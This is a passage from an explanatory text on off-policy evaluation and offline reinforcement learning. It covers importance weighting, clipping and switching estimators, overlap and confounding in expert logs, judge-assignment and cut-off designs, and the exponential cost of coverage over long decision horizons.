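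Their simulation shows why an analyst might want to treat common and rare actions differently. The target policy chooses uniformly among k actions. The logging policy gives √k of these a propensity of only 1/k² and spreads the rest of its probability evenly, and the log has 1.5k records. With 100 actions, for instance, ten are very rare and the log has 150 records. Ma and colleagues increased k and averaged over 100,000 trials at each size:

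- Plain averages for every action had an error that did not shrink. With so few records, nearly a fifth of the ordinary actions never appear, and this method scores them as zero.
- The inverse propensity estimator's mean squared error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, because the very rare actions have enormous weights.
- An estimator that used weights for the ordinary actions and plain averages for the very rare ones had an error that shrank in proportion to 1/n.

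Estimation is harder when the analyst doesn't know the propensities, as with most records of human decisions. Ma and colleagues prove that for some target policies that spread their choices over s actions, any estimator can have a mean squared error about s times that of the best estimator with known propensities, ignoring a logarithmic factor. But if the propensities have a guaranteed floor, and n times that floor is at least the logarithm of the number of actions, plain averages are again optimal up to a constant factor. With 1,000 actions, this condition means at least about seven expected records of the rarest action.

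### Clipping and switching

If a few cases have very large weights, an analyst can accept some bias to get rid of them. Clipping puts a cap c on each weight:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, c) · rᵢ

If the weights are clipped at c and rewards are between 0 and 1, the variance is at most c · V(π) / n, however small the propensities are. But the estimate is too low on average, because each action with a weight w above c counts for only c/w of its value.

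Whether this is a good trade depends on the length of the log. A policy that refunds 90 per cent of tickets and calls back the other 10 per cent has a value of 0.52, with weights of 1 for refunds and 10 for call-backs. In a log of 100 tickets, where about one is a call-back, the typical error (root mean squared error) is 0.094. A cap of 5 lowers it to 0.072, although it makes the estimate 0.035 too low on average. In the desk's log of 10,000 tickets, the same cap raises the typical error from 0.009 to 0.036, because the variance was already small and the bias does not shrink with more data. A sensible cap therefore rises as the log grows.

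*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for rewards in a range of width 1, the clipping bias is at most the variance of the weights divided by c − 1, where c is the cap. Clipping therefore adds little bias when the target policy stays close to the logging policy. For the policy of always calling back, the variance of the weights is 99, so a cap of 50 gives a bound of about 2, which is uninformative because a success rate lies between 0 and 1.

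Recent experiments suggest that the exact cap often matters little:

- *Beyond IPS* (2026) simulates an advertising system at several levels of overlap. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of each other. Where the effective sample size was 20 to 40 per cent of the log, all three lowered the error by 4.1 to 8.2 points compared with using no weights.
- *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests clipping on logs with a propensity floor, so that the weights were already bounded. Clipping didn't help, and with a cap of 5 the 99th percentile of the error rose from 0.078 to 0.085. Large weights did tend to accompany large errors, but both came from the thin data, and capping the weights added no data.

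Switching is a less crude version of the same idea. Wang and colleagues keep the importance weights up to a threshold τ and use the reward model for every action whose weight exceeds it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ · 1(wᵢ ≤ τ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) · 1(w(xᵢ, a) > τ)

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero gives a pure reward model, and a very high one gives the inverse propensity estimator. The bias is the model's average error on the actions above the threshold, times the probability that the target policy chooses one of them. Since that error is unknown, Wang and colleagues choose τ to minimize the estimated variance plus a bias term that assumes the largest possible model error. This tends to favor higher thresholds, which rely more on the logged data and less on the model.

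They tested it on ten classification data sets, which they turned into decision logs by treating each label as an action and giving a reward of 1 for the correct one. Combining switching with doubly robust estimation did best overall, in some cases by orders of magnitude, and its advantage grew when they replaced half of the rewards with coin tosses. The methods it beat included clipping with renormalised weights.

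The methods compare as follows when used to evaluate the policy of always calling back from the desk's log of 10,000 tickets. A fixed guess of 0.50 replaces the reward model.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.70 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Weights capped at 50 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.35 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
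| Switching at a threshold of 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

Switching has no variance here because it ignores all the call-back tickets and returns the guess. A poorly chosen cap or threshold can therefore add far more error than it removes by reducing variance. The likely accuracy of a fitted reward model for rare actions is a separate problem.

### What high variance does to a learner

Someone evaluating one policy gets an imprecise estimate. A learner that searches for the best policy has a worse problem, because it tends to choose policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose the help desk had twenty further responses, each with a propensity of 0.01 and a true success rate of 0.50. With the inverse propensity estimator, the highest of the twenty estimates would average more than 0.63, which is above the 0.60 for always repairing, even though always repairing is better.

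Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* with two policies and 1,000 sampled individuals. The logging policy often took the better policy's actions but rarely took the worse policy's, so the estimate for the worse policy varies much more, and the learner picks that policy 36.5 per cent of the time.

Their remedy is a doubly robust estimator that drops the weighted correction wherever the inverse propensity exceeds a threshold, leaving only the reward model's prediction. Earlier methods usually tuned such a threshold by trial on the data. Liu and colleagues derive a formula that gives the best threshold for each candidate policy, so that the learner can adjust it while it searches. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula minimises an estimate of

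(share of cases above the threshold)² + (2/n) · average squared weight of the cases below it

For the policy of always calling back, the method keeps the weights because the penalty for keeping them is 2 / (nμ) = 0.02, while the penalty for dropping them is 1. It would drop them only if the expected number of call-backs in the whole log were below two, which is close to the point at which Ma and colleagues give up on an action.

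Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one in its class. The limit grows with the square root of the largest estimated error among the candidate policies, so one badly covered candidate can weaken the guarantee for the whole search. The proof assumes known propensities, no confounding and strict overlap, though the minimum propensity may be small. They report higher expected profits than baseline methods in an application to selling insurance, but the theorem covers an exact search for the best policy, which their practical algorithm only approximates.

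Girard and colleagues measured how learning degrades as the floor on propensities falls. They built an artificial problem with yes-or-no rewards and K actions. Their logging policy chose uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise followed a rule that strongly favours certain actions in each context, so every action had a propensity of at least ε/K. They then lowered ε, kept the rest of the problem fixed, and computed the true value of the policies that different methods learned.

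Every method got worse as the floor fell, including inverse propensity weighting, a pure reward model and doubly robust estimation. Girard and colleagues' method, which clips the weights and penalises policies whose weights vary widely, did best at every floor. Its lead was clearest at moderate overlap, where clipping steadied the estimates without discarding much of the log. At extremely low floors it also did poorly, though it declined less than the others. The ranking may not carry over to other logs, because the test used one artificial problem and the researchers designed the winning method themselves. The variance formula predicts the general decline, since lowering ε makes some of the weights larger for any policy that departs from the logging rule.

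## Why detailed records and consistent experts leave less overlap

The invented help desk chose its responses at random, with the same probabilities for every ticket. Professionals such as doctors and experienced clerks rarely do this. They pick the action that seems to suit each case, so propensities differ from case to case, and whatever prompted the choice often affects the outcome too.

### Confounding and the usual cure

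An unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome, called a confounder, can badly distort an estimate. In an invented variant of the help desk, one customer in five is handy with tools. The clerks can hear this on the phone but don't write it down, and they offer repairs mostly to these customers.

| Customers | Share of tickets | Probability of a repair | Repairs among 10,000 tickets | Success rate of repairs |
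|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handy | 0.20 | 0.37 | 740 | 0.90 |
| Others | 0.80 | 0.02 | 160 | 0.525 |

The desk still repairs 9 per cent of tickets overall, and repairs would still succeed 60 per cent of the time if every customer got one. But the log shows 750 successes in 900 repairs, or 83 per cent, because most of the customers who got a repair were handy.

The usual solution is to record more about each case. If the clerks had ticked a box for handy customers, an analyst could estimate the success rate in each group and weight the two rates by the groups' shares of all tickets: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.525 = 0.60. This works if the log records every shared cause of the action and the outcome. Analysts cannot verify this from the log alone, so they tend to collect as many facts about each case as they can and hope the important ones are among them.

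When the analysis uses the box, the 160 repairs offered to customers who weren't handy have to represent 8,000 tickets. For a policy of always repairing, the largest importance weight rises from 11 to 50, and the standard error is about 0.032, twice what it would be if the clerks had offered repairs regardless of handiness. If the clerks had never offered repairs to customers who weren't handy, the box would show that overlap fails for four tickets in five. Without the box, the same log would seem to give every customer a propensity of 0.09, which would hide the failure without fixing it.

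### Small differences add up

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this trade-off is general. Each additional fact in the record makes confounding less likely but also makes the action easier to predict, and when an analyst can predict the action with near certainty, there is almost no overlap.

Suppose doctors give a drug to half their patients, and each patient's file is made up of yes-or-no fields. Every field is "yes" for 55 per cent of the treated patients and 45 per cent of the untreated ones, and within each group the fields are independent of each other. The best possible guess about whether a patient got the drug is right 55 per cent of the time using one field, 62 per cent using ten, 84 per cent using a hundred, and 99.9 per cent using a thousand.

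D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a theorem about strict overlap. They consider a choice between two actions and a floor η, so that every patient's propensity for treatment lies between η and 1 − η. That sounds like a condition on one patient at a time, but it also restricts how different the treated and untreated groups can be as a whole. If half the patients receive treatment and the file has p fields, then

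average difference between the groups' means ≤ √(v · B / p), where B = 1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4

The average is over the fields. The largest variance of any weighted sum of the fields whose squared weights add up to 1 is v, which measures how strongly the fields move together. If the fields are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, v is 1.

The proof has two steps. By Bayes' theorem, a floor on propensities caps how much more common any kind of patient can be in one group than in the other. With a floor of 0.1, the ratio is at most nine to one. This cap in turn limits the gap between the groups on any score that an analyst might compute from the file. The gap can be at most √B standard deviations of the score, which is 2.67 for a floor of 0.1, and B does not depend on the number of fields. Since an analyst can add many small differences together into one score, the differences have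 to shrink as the fields multiply. For independent fields, in standard deviations, the limits are:

| Fields in the file | Largest average difference, floor of 0.1 | Largest average difference, floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The fields in the example differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a thousand such fields are incompatible with a floor of 0.1. The bound describes the population from which the log comes, so adding more patients from the same hospital doesn't change it.

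A single field can break strict overlap. If blood pressure is normally distributed among both treated and untreated patients, and the two distributions differ at all, then propensities come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 for patients with extreme readings, however similar the groups are on average.

Detailed records can still have good overlap under some assumptions. If a thousand fields mostly reflect a few underlying facts, such as how frail a patient is, v grows along with p and the bound stays loose. The bound also adds little if the doctors look at only five fields, because the propensity then depends on those five alone and overlap in them guarantees overlap in the whole file. The five fields must then also account for all confounding.

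Other assumptions concern outcomes. If a drug helps every patient by the same amount, an analyst can measure the effect among patients whom doctors sometimes treat and sometimes don't, and then apply it to everyone. If one severity score captures everything in the file that predicts the outcome, the treated and untreated groups need to overlap only in severity. Such assumptions are claims about patients whose outcomes under the other action nobody saw.

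### Checking a log by predicting its actions

The same paper shows that if every propensity e(x) lies between η and 1 − η, no model can predict the action with an accuracy above 1 − η. The best guess in each case is the more likely action, which is right with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is larger. Neither can exceed 1 − η, so the average accuracy can't either.

An analyst can test for poor overlap by training a model on part of the log to predict which of two actions the decider took, then measuring its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the training records would be misleading, because a flexible model can score close to 100 per cent by memorising them. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time on the rest, the propensity floor is at most 0.01. Importance weights divide by the propensity, so a policy that takes the less likely action in every case would then have some weights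 of 100 or more, and estimates of its value would have high variance.

D'Amour and colleagues also show how many cases an analyst could keep by discarding those with extreme propensities:

share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − accuracy) / η

When the kept cases are those with propensities between η and 1 − η, even the best guess of the action is wrong with probability at least η in each of them. They therefore add at least η times their share to the overall error rate, so their share can be at most the error rate divided by η. If a model predicts the action with 99 per cent accuracy, at most 10 per cent of cases have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. At 95 per cent accuracy, the limit is 50 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it is 100 per cent, which does not restrict the share.

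The test can reveal poor overlap but can't confirm that overlap is good. Low accuracy may only mean that the model is weak. Even the best possible model's accuracy understates the problem, because accuracy is an average and the floor depends on the most extreme case. With ten fields of the kind described above, the best accuracy is 62 per cent, so the test shows only that the floor is at most 0.38. The true floor is 0.12, for patients whose ten answers all point the same way.

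High accuracy may only reflect that one action is common. At the original help desk, a model that always guesses "refund" is right nine times out of ten without using the ticket. The bound still holds, because it depends on how rare the other actions are, whatever the reason. With K possible actions, the least likely one has a propensity of at most (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1) in some context. For the help desk this bound is 0.033, and the actual propensity of replacement is zero.

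### Experts who treat like cases alike

Suppose an expert's choices depend only on facts in the file, and she always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A model with enough data could predict all her actions, so the floor is zero. The log can show how well her choices worked, but it contains no case in which she treated the same kind of patient differently.

Real expert logs do contain similar cases with different actions, so something must have caused the difference, but the log doesn't show what. If the cause had no other bearing on the outcome, such as a slip of the mouse or who happened to answer the phone, the variation is as good as a small randomised trial. If it was an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcome, comparing the cases is misleading.

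The estimate depends on why the help desk's clerks offered 160 repairs to customers who aren't handy. If they clicked the wrong button, about 84 of the repairs would succeed, which matches the true rate for such customers. But if they offered a repair because the caller described a loose cable, which almost anyone can fix, 152 might succeed. The analyst would then conclude that repairs work for 95 per cent of customers who aren't handy, and would estimate 0.94 for always repairing when the truth is 0.60.

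The risk of bias is greatest where the expert is most consistent. If she departs from her usual choice once in fifty cases, she probably had a reason, and the inverse propensity estimator multiplies the outcomes of those cases by 50. An expert who is almost equally likely to choose either of two treatments gives better evidence, because a very small consideration can decide her choice.

In criminal justice, at least, much of the variation in decisions seems to be chance. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan summarises studies in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. This inconsistency is unfair to defendants but useful for learning. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a model in which noise in people's decisions lets an algorithm correct their bias. The larger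 the bias, the less noise the algorithm needs, presumably because a big mistake shows up in a few cases. Removing a bias completely requires extreme conditions, however, and the paper considers it more plausible that algorithms trained this way will only reduce it.

Training staff to follow a guideline closely usually helps an organisation's customers, but it also removes the exceptions that might have shown that the guideline is wrong.

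### Judges who differ in strictness

Logged decisions can also depend on chance because of who makes them. If cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others, the decision in a defendant's case depends partly on which judge he happens to get.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers asked whether a machine-learning model could make that prediction better than judges.

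The log of past cases shows whether a released defendant committed a crime before trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. The outcomes of released defendants with similar files can't reliably fill this gap, because the judge may have treated them differently after seeing something in court that the files omit. However, an analyst can reasonably assume that jailing a released defendant would have prevented any crime he committed outside. The analyst can therefore use the log to evaluate rules that jail some of the people whom judges released, but not rules that release people whom judges jailed.

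Randomly assigning defendants to judges makes the one-sided evidence useful. In an invented example, a lenient and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. An algorithm then picks the 100 defendants it considers riskiest from the lenient judge's 900 releases, as if to jail them too. Suppose 60 of those 100 had committed a crime. That leaves 120 who did among the remaining 800, compared with 150 for the strict judge at the same release rate. Because random assignment gave both judges the same mix of defendants, the difference comes from who was jailed. Every outcome in the calculation is on record, so information that the judges saw but the file omits can't distort it.

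Computer scientists call this procedure contraction because it only shrinks the set of released defendants. It can't evaluate a release rate above that of the most lenient judge, and it also counts that judge's jailings as the algorithm's.

Kleinberg and colleagues report larger gains from a policy simulation. Crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Contraction alone cannot produce these figures. A rule that jails 41.9 per cent fewer people has to release some whom the judges jailed, and so does a rule that jails the same number but chooses them differently. What those people would have done has to be estimated, so the figures rest partly on outcomes that nobody observed. Whether they show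 a machine surpassing human judges is a further question, and the researchers point out that judges may care about things the model did not predict, such as violence in particular or racial inequity.

This works only if the judge's name stays out of the context. An analyst who adjusts for the name along with everything else on record makes the action easier to predict and loses the variation that random assignment provides. D'Amour and colleagues repeat the general advice to leave out facts that affect the action but have no other link to the outcome.

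Economists more often use differences between judges to estimate the effect of a decision. Suppose one judge supervises 30 of every 100 defendants and 26 of the 100 reoffend, while another supervises 50 and 22 reoffend. The second judge supervises 20 more people and four fewer reoffend, which suggests that supervision prevents a new offence for one in five of those 20. This calculation assumes that the second judge would supervise everyone the first would. If the judges disagree about who needs supervision, the 20 is the number only the second would supervise minus the number only the first would. *Deterrence Effects* makes this objection to the standard method, which requires judges to act as if they all ranked defendants alike and so rules out differences in skill. Contraction avoids the problem because it counts the actual outcomes of one judge's releases.

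In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use random assignment to study the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. Comparing those rates directly can mislead if the groups differ in ways the case file does not show. To correct for this, the researchers need each group's average risk of misconduct, including the risk of people who stayed in jail. Judges who release more defendants leave fewer outcomes missing, so comparing judges helps estimate the rest. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the gap in New York City to the judges' decisions rather than to differences missing from the file. But any estimate for defendants whom every judge jails has to extend a trend beyond the data.

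### Cut-off rules

If a shop sends a coupon to every customer whose score is above 50 and to no one else, the score explains the whole decision. Unlike an expert with private reasons, this rule leaves no room for confounding, but it also leaves no overlap.

The only comparison left is between customers just on either side of the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers it under the heading "Causal inference with no overlap".

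In the Mercari coupon study by Narita and colleagues, the company's software predicted how much a coupon would change each customer's purchases and recommended one for the top 80 per cent. The prediction used more than 200 facts about each customer, which made the boundary between customers who were recommended a coupon and those who were not complicated. To find the customers near this boundary, the researchers drew 100 random points around each customer's data and checked whether the rule would recommend a coupon at each point. If the recommendation was always the same, the customer was too far from the boundary to be useful.

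Of 89,486 customers, between 2,758 and 9,602 remained, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. The estimates for how much a coupon recommendation raised a customer's purchases were:

| Method | Customers used | Effect, as a share of average purchases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest neighbourhood | 2,758 | +0.35 | 0.59 |
| Largest neighbourhood | 9,602 | +0.72 | 0.21 |
| Simple comparison of customers with and without a recommendation | 89,486 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

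A simple comparison across the whole log suggests that coupons reduce spending. Narita and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which tended to pick customers who were unlikely to buy much anyway. Near the rule's decision boundary, the estimated effect becomes positive, but in the smallest neighbourhood it is too noisy to distinguish from zero. A larger neighbourhood gives a less noisy estimate but includes customers who are less alike.

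Mercari keeps 10 per cent of each purchase, so a wider campaign is profitable if it raises purchases by more than ten times the cost of the coupons. The estimated ratio of added purchases to coupon cost was between 80 and 134. If the coupon's effect varies between customers, this supports only a small change, such as lowering the cut-off slightly. Even the case for that is less certain than the ratio implies, because the ratio's standard error in the smallest neighbourhood was 130.

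Narita and colleagues also simulated 50,000 cases in which the constant-effect assumption held. A fixed rule decided 99 per cent of the cases, and the other 1 per cent were decided at random. The typical error was 0.118 when they used only the 500 or so randomised cases. Adding cases near the rule's edges raised the number of usable cases to between about 1,900 and 33,000 and reduced the error to between 0.112 and 0.115.

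## How the problem grows over sequences of decisions

The help desk tickets, bail cases and coupons each involve one decision and one outcome, but many records contain a series of decisions. Doctors adjust a patient's treatment for days, and a support agent may send a customer twenty messages before anyone knows whether the problem is solved. Each action changes the situation for the next decision, and the log holds evidence about a target policy's results only if the policy's actions match the logged ones many times in a row.

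### States, episodes and horizon

An episode is a sequence of linked decisions, such as those made during one patient's stay in intensive care. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. The state is what the decision-maker knows at each decision. It plays the same role as the context did for single decisions, except that earlier actions influence it. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

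For sequences of decisions, a policy's value is its average total reward per episode. The goal of offline reinforcement learning is to learn a good policy for such sequences from a fixed log, without new trials.

### Importance weights multiply

The probability of an episode under a target policy π is a product:

p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

Under the logging policy it is the same product with μ in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels every factor that describes how the world responds, and leaves

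w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H)]

An analyst can compute the weight without knowing how patients or customers respond to decisions. But the weight is a product with one factor for each decision. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given state, a single logged action that differs from the policy's action makes the whole weight zero.

Suppose a log has 10,000 episodes of 50 decisions each, and the logging policy chooses the target policy's action with probability 0.9 every time. The chance of agreeing on all 50 decisions is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, so only about 52 episodes match the target policy throughout, and each gets a weight of 194.

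Sequences of rare actions disappear from the log after far fewer decisions than sequences of common ones. In an invented extension of the help desk example, some customers have a device that keeps failing, and the desk picks a response to each failure with its usual probabilities. A policy of repairing the device three times in a row matches 0.09³ of the episodes, or about 7 in 10,000, compared with 900 in 10,000 when each customer needs only one decision.

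The table gives the effective sample size of a log of 10,000 episodes for three target policies.

| Decisions per episode | Always refund | Refund half, repair half | Always repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 3,270 | 900 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 350 | 7 |
| 10 | 3,490 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 50 | 52 | below 1 | below 1 |

Randomising does not prevent the decline. Under the half-and-half policy, for example, the average squared weight for one decision is 3.06. If the desk's choices are independent of each other, the average squared weight for H decisions is 3.06 to the power H, which is above 70,000 by the tenth decision. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon".

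A reward that arrives at the third decision can't depend on the fourth, so an analyst can weight it by the factors for the first three decisions alone. This lowers the variance of the estimate without changing its average. It helps when rewards arrive along the way, as with successive repairs, but not when the only outcome comes at the end, such as whether a patient survives. Self-normalising the weights also helps, but the exponential dependence on the number of decisions generally remains.

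### Weighting by the situations a policy visits

Episodes with different histories often pass through the same situations. A taxi that turned left and then right may end up at the same corner as one that turned right and then left, and from there on their histories no longer matter. Liu and colleagues use this to avoid the product. Let d_π(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s over the long run. The average reward per decision is

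Σₛ d_π(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · q(s, a)

where q is the mean immediate reward. An analyst can therefore weight each logged decision separately, by

[d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] · [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

The first ratio corrects for how often each policy reaches the situation, and the second corrects for what it does there. There are two ratios however long the episode is.

Their motivating example has an odd number of states arranged in a circle and two actions, a step clockwise and a step counterclockwise. Suppose the logging policy steps clockwise 90% of the time and the target policy steps counterclockwise 90% of the time. Weighting whole histories gives an average squared weight of 8.1 for one step and more than a billion for ten. Both policies spend the same share of their time in every state, because going round the circle in either direction visits all the states equally. The state ratio is therefore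 1, and each logged step gets a weight of 9 or 1/9 however long the history is.

In most problems nobody knows the state ratio, since the target policy has never run. Liu and colleagues recover it from a balance condition: over the long run, the time that a policy spends in a state must equal the flow into that state. In terms of the log, the right ratios satisfy, for every state s′,

ratio(s′) = average of ratio(s) · π(a | s) / μ(a | s), over logged moves from s into s′

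They prove that only the true ratio, up to a constant factor, satisfies this at every state. When states are detailed, a log rarely contains two moves into the same state, so an analyst can't average over those moves directly. Their method instead searches for ratios that show no imbalance when checked with a large family of test functions.

In a taxi simulator with 2,000 states, this method came close to the accuracy of running the target policy. It also improved as episodes got longer, while methods that weight histories got worse. The test was made easier by the fact that the logging policy was fairly similar to the target policy, being a mixture of that policy and one from an earlier stage of the same training run.

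The saving depends on three conditions:

- The logging policy must visit every state with some positive frequency. A missing state is as damaging as an unsupported action.
- The state must contain everything that affects what happens next.
- Different histories must lead to the same state. If the state is the whole history, only one path leads to each state, the state ratio is exactly the product of the earlier action ratios, and the method saves nothing.

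Including more of the past in the state makes the Markov assumption more believable but worsens overlap, just as adding fields to a patient's file worsens it for a single decision. Liu and colleagues also point to proofs that, in the worst case, the error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon. Their method works because many practical problems are easier than the worst case.

### Coverage for every policy and for one

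Coverage is overlap for sequences. A simple measure compares the share of decisions that consist of action a in state s under the target policy with the share in the log:

C = largest value, over all s and a, of d_π(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

C is 1 if the log comes from the target policy itself, and infinite if that policy ever reaches a state missing from the log or takes an action the log doesn't contain for that state.

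The older theory requires a finite C for every policy a learner might consider. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a fairly strong requirement, since the data must cover all reachable states. A hospital's log would have to include patients in every condition that any sequence of treatments could cause, even treatments no doctor would consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) identifies this requirement as one of the field's two main difficulties and uses a milder one, coverage of a single policy.

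Single-policy coverage requires only that the log include the situations that one good policy would reach. Careful doctors' records might cover a slightly better version of careful treatment while containing nothing about reckless treatment. But a learner doesn't know in advance which policies are good and which only look good because of lucky outcomes in sparse data. The usual way to avoid choosing a lucky policy is to use a pessimistic algorithm, which rates an action lower when data about it are scarce. Even so, if the log doesn't cover the best way to treat patients, single-policy coverage of a worse one doesn't guarantee that the learner can find it.

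### The cost of fixing the logging policy in advance

Coverage describes an existing log. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how good a log can be if somebody has to choose the logging policy before seeing any data and then stick to it. This happens in fields such as healthcare, where people must approve a data collection procedure before it starts.

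Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each, and ε the shortfall from the best policy that a learner may tolerate. Xiao and colleagues prove that for some problems, any learner needs at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes, even with the best logging policy. The proof uses a kind of combination lock. The states form a chain, and in each one a single action leads to the next link. Every other action leads to a dead end, from which there is no return. All rewards are zero except at the last link, where the correct action earns a small gain in one version of the world and an equal loss in the other. The learner has to find out which version it is in.

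Whoever chooses the logging policy doesn't know the combination, so the correct action in each state may be the one the policy takes least often. With A actions, that action has probability at most 1/A. An episode therefore takes all H correct actions with probability at most 1/A^H, and all other episodes look the same in both worlds.

With four actions and ten decisions, at most about one episode in a million is informative. For a tolerated shortfall of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof's formula requires about 21 million episodes. With twenty decisions, it requires about a million times as many. The best logging policy chooses all actions with equal probability, because favouring any action makes some sequence of actions rarer.

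The S − 1 appears in the exponent because one state is the dead end and the others form the chain. If the goal is the average reward over an unlimited future, no finite log is enough for every problem, because the reward that determines the best policy may be reachable only through a step with an arbitrarily small chance of success.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially because the data are collected passively, not because the problem is large. With four actions, a chain of ten links and a dead end has 11 states and 44 combinations of state and action. A researcher with a simulator that can start in any state could test each combination, and the number of trials would grow roughly in proportion to the number of combinations, times a power of the horizon. A learner that can adjust its actions as the data come in also avoids the exponential growth.

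### Why a good starting policy does not help

Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential term remains even when the logging policy is already good. Suppose the logging policy is within 2ε of the best possible value and the learner wants to get within ε. In the lock problem, the best policy earns at most 2ε, so a logging policy that walks into the dead end nearly every time, and earns about zero, is still close to optimal. Its log has almost no evidence about the chain, which is where the remaining improvement lies.

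A logging policy can have a high value without covering the best policy well. Experienced staff may earn most of the available reward without ever trying anything close to the sequence of actions that would earn the rest. This also affects how to interpret published successes. Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks for offline learning and found that the promising results nearly always came from logs made by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, a way of collecting data that they call unrealistic. Such logs cover the best actions because the noise adds variation around them.

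They conclude that learning from passive logs is tractable if either the horizon or the number of states is small. A short horizon helps because there are fewer possible action sequences. With four actions and three decisions, a uniformly random policy follows any given sequence once in 64 episodes on average.

The argument about few states has a gap. It relies on the claim that, with A actions and S states, a random policy reaches any combination of state and action at most A^S times less often than a target policy does, at any point in the episode. In a two-state counterexample, one of four actions keeps a customer and the other three lose the customer for good. A policy that always picks the right action still has every customer at the tenth decision. A random policy still has the customer and picks the right action at that decision in about one in a million episodes, but the claimed limit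 is a factor of 16. Having few states still prevents the data needed from growing exponentially with the horizon, because a short route then leads to every state that matters, but the amount can grow faster than the formula implies.

### A log with good coverage may still not be enough

The lock problem is hard because the log almost never reaches the important state. Foster and colleagues prove that a log can meet the coverage requirement for every policy, with C at most 16, and still leave a learner unable to choose between two actions.

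The learner has just two candidate value functions (functions that give the expected future reward of each action in each state) and knows that one of them is right. In the starting state, action 1 leads to a known reward. Action 2 leads to one of very many intermediate states, and from there to one of two end states, X, worth 1, or Y, worth 0.

The difficulty is that the log also contains intermediate states that no policy can reach, and nobody has marked which ones they are. From these, the path leads to Y or to a third end, Z, whose reward never appears in the log. Leaving out the discount for delay, the two possible worlds are:

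| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged moves that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged moves that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of logged moves that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
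| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Action 2 is worse in World 1 and better in World 2, but the logged moves have the same overall frequencies in both. Telling the worlds apart requires seeing the same intermediate state more than once. A state that has led to X is reachable, so later moves from it can be used to estimate the chance of X from reachable states. With a million intermediate states, a log of 300 moves from them would have about a 96% chance of containing no repeated state. Foster and colleagues show that the number of records required grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so no fixed number of records is enough for all problems.

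Coverage still holds because no policy can reach Z or the states that lead to it, so a log doesn't need to include them. The harm comes from the extra data on unreachable states. Without those data, counting how often the remaining states lead to X would be enough.

This construction can't arise in a log collected by running real policies, because such a log contains only states that some policy reaches. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for these logs, using unhelpful states that are rare under ordinary behaviour but common in the data. The number of records needed must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially in C or in the effective horizon.

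These theorems describe worst cases, and they don't apply to problems with few states, because the log revisits each state. Learners with large state spaces need a further assumption. The usual one is Bellman completeness, which means that if the learner takes any candidate value function and computes the values it implies one step earlier, the result is also a candidate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* points out that adding candidates can make this assumption fail more badly, so a larger model is not automatically safer.

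### What remains when coverage fails

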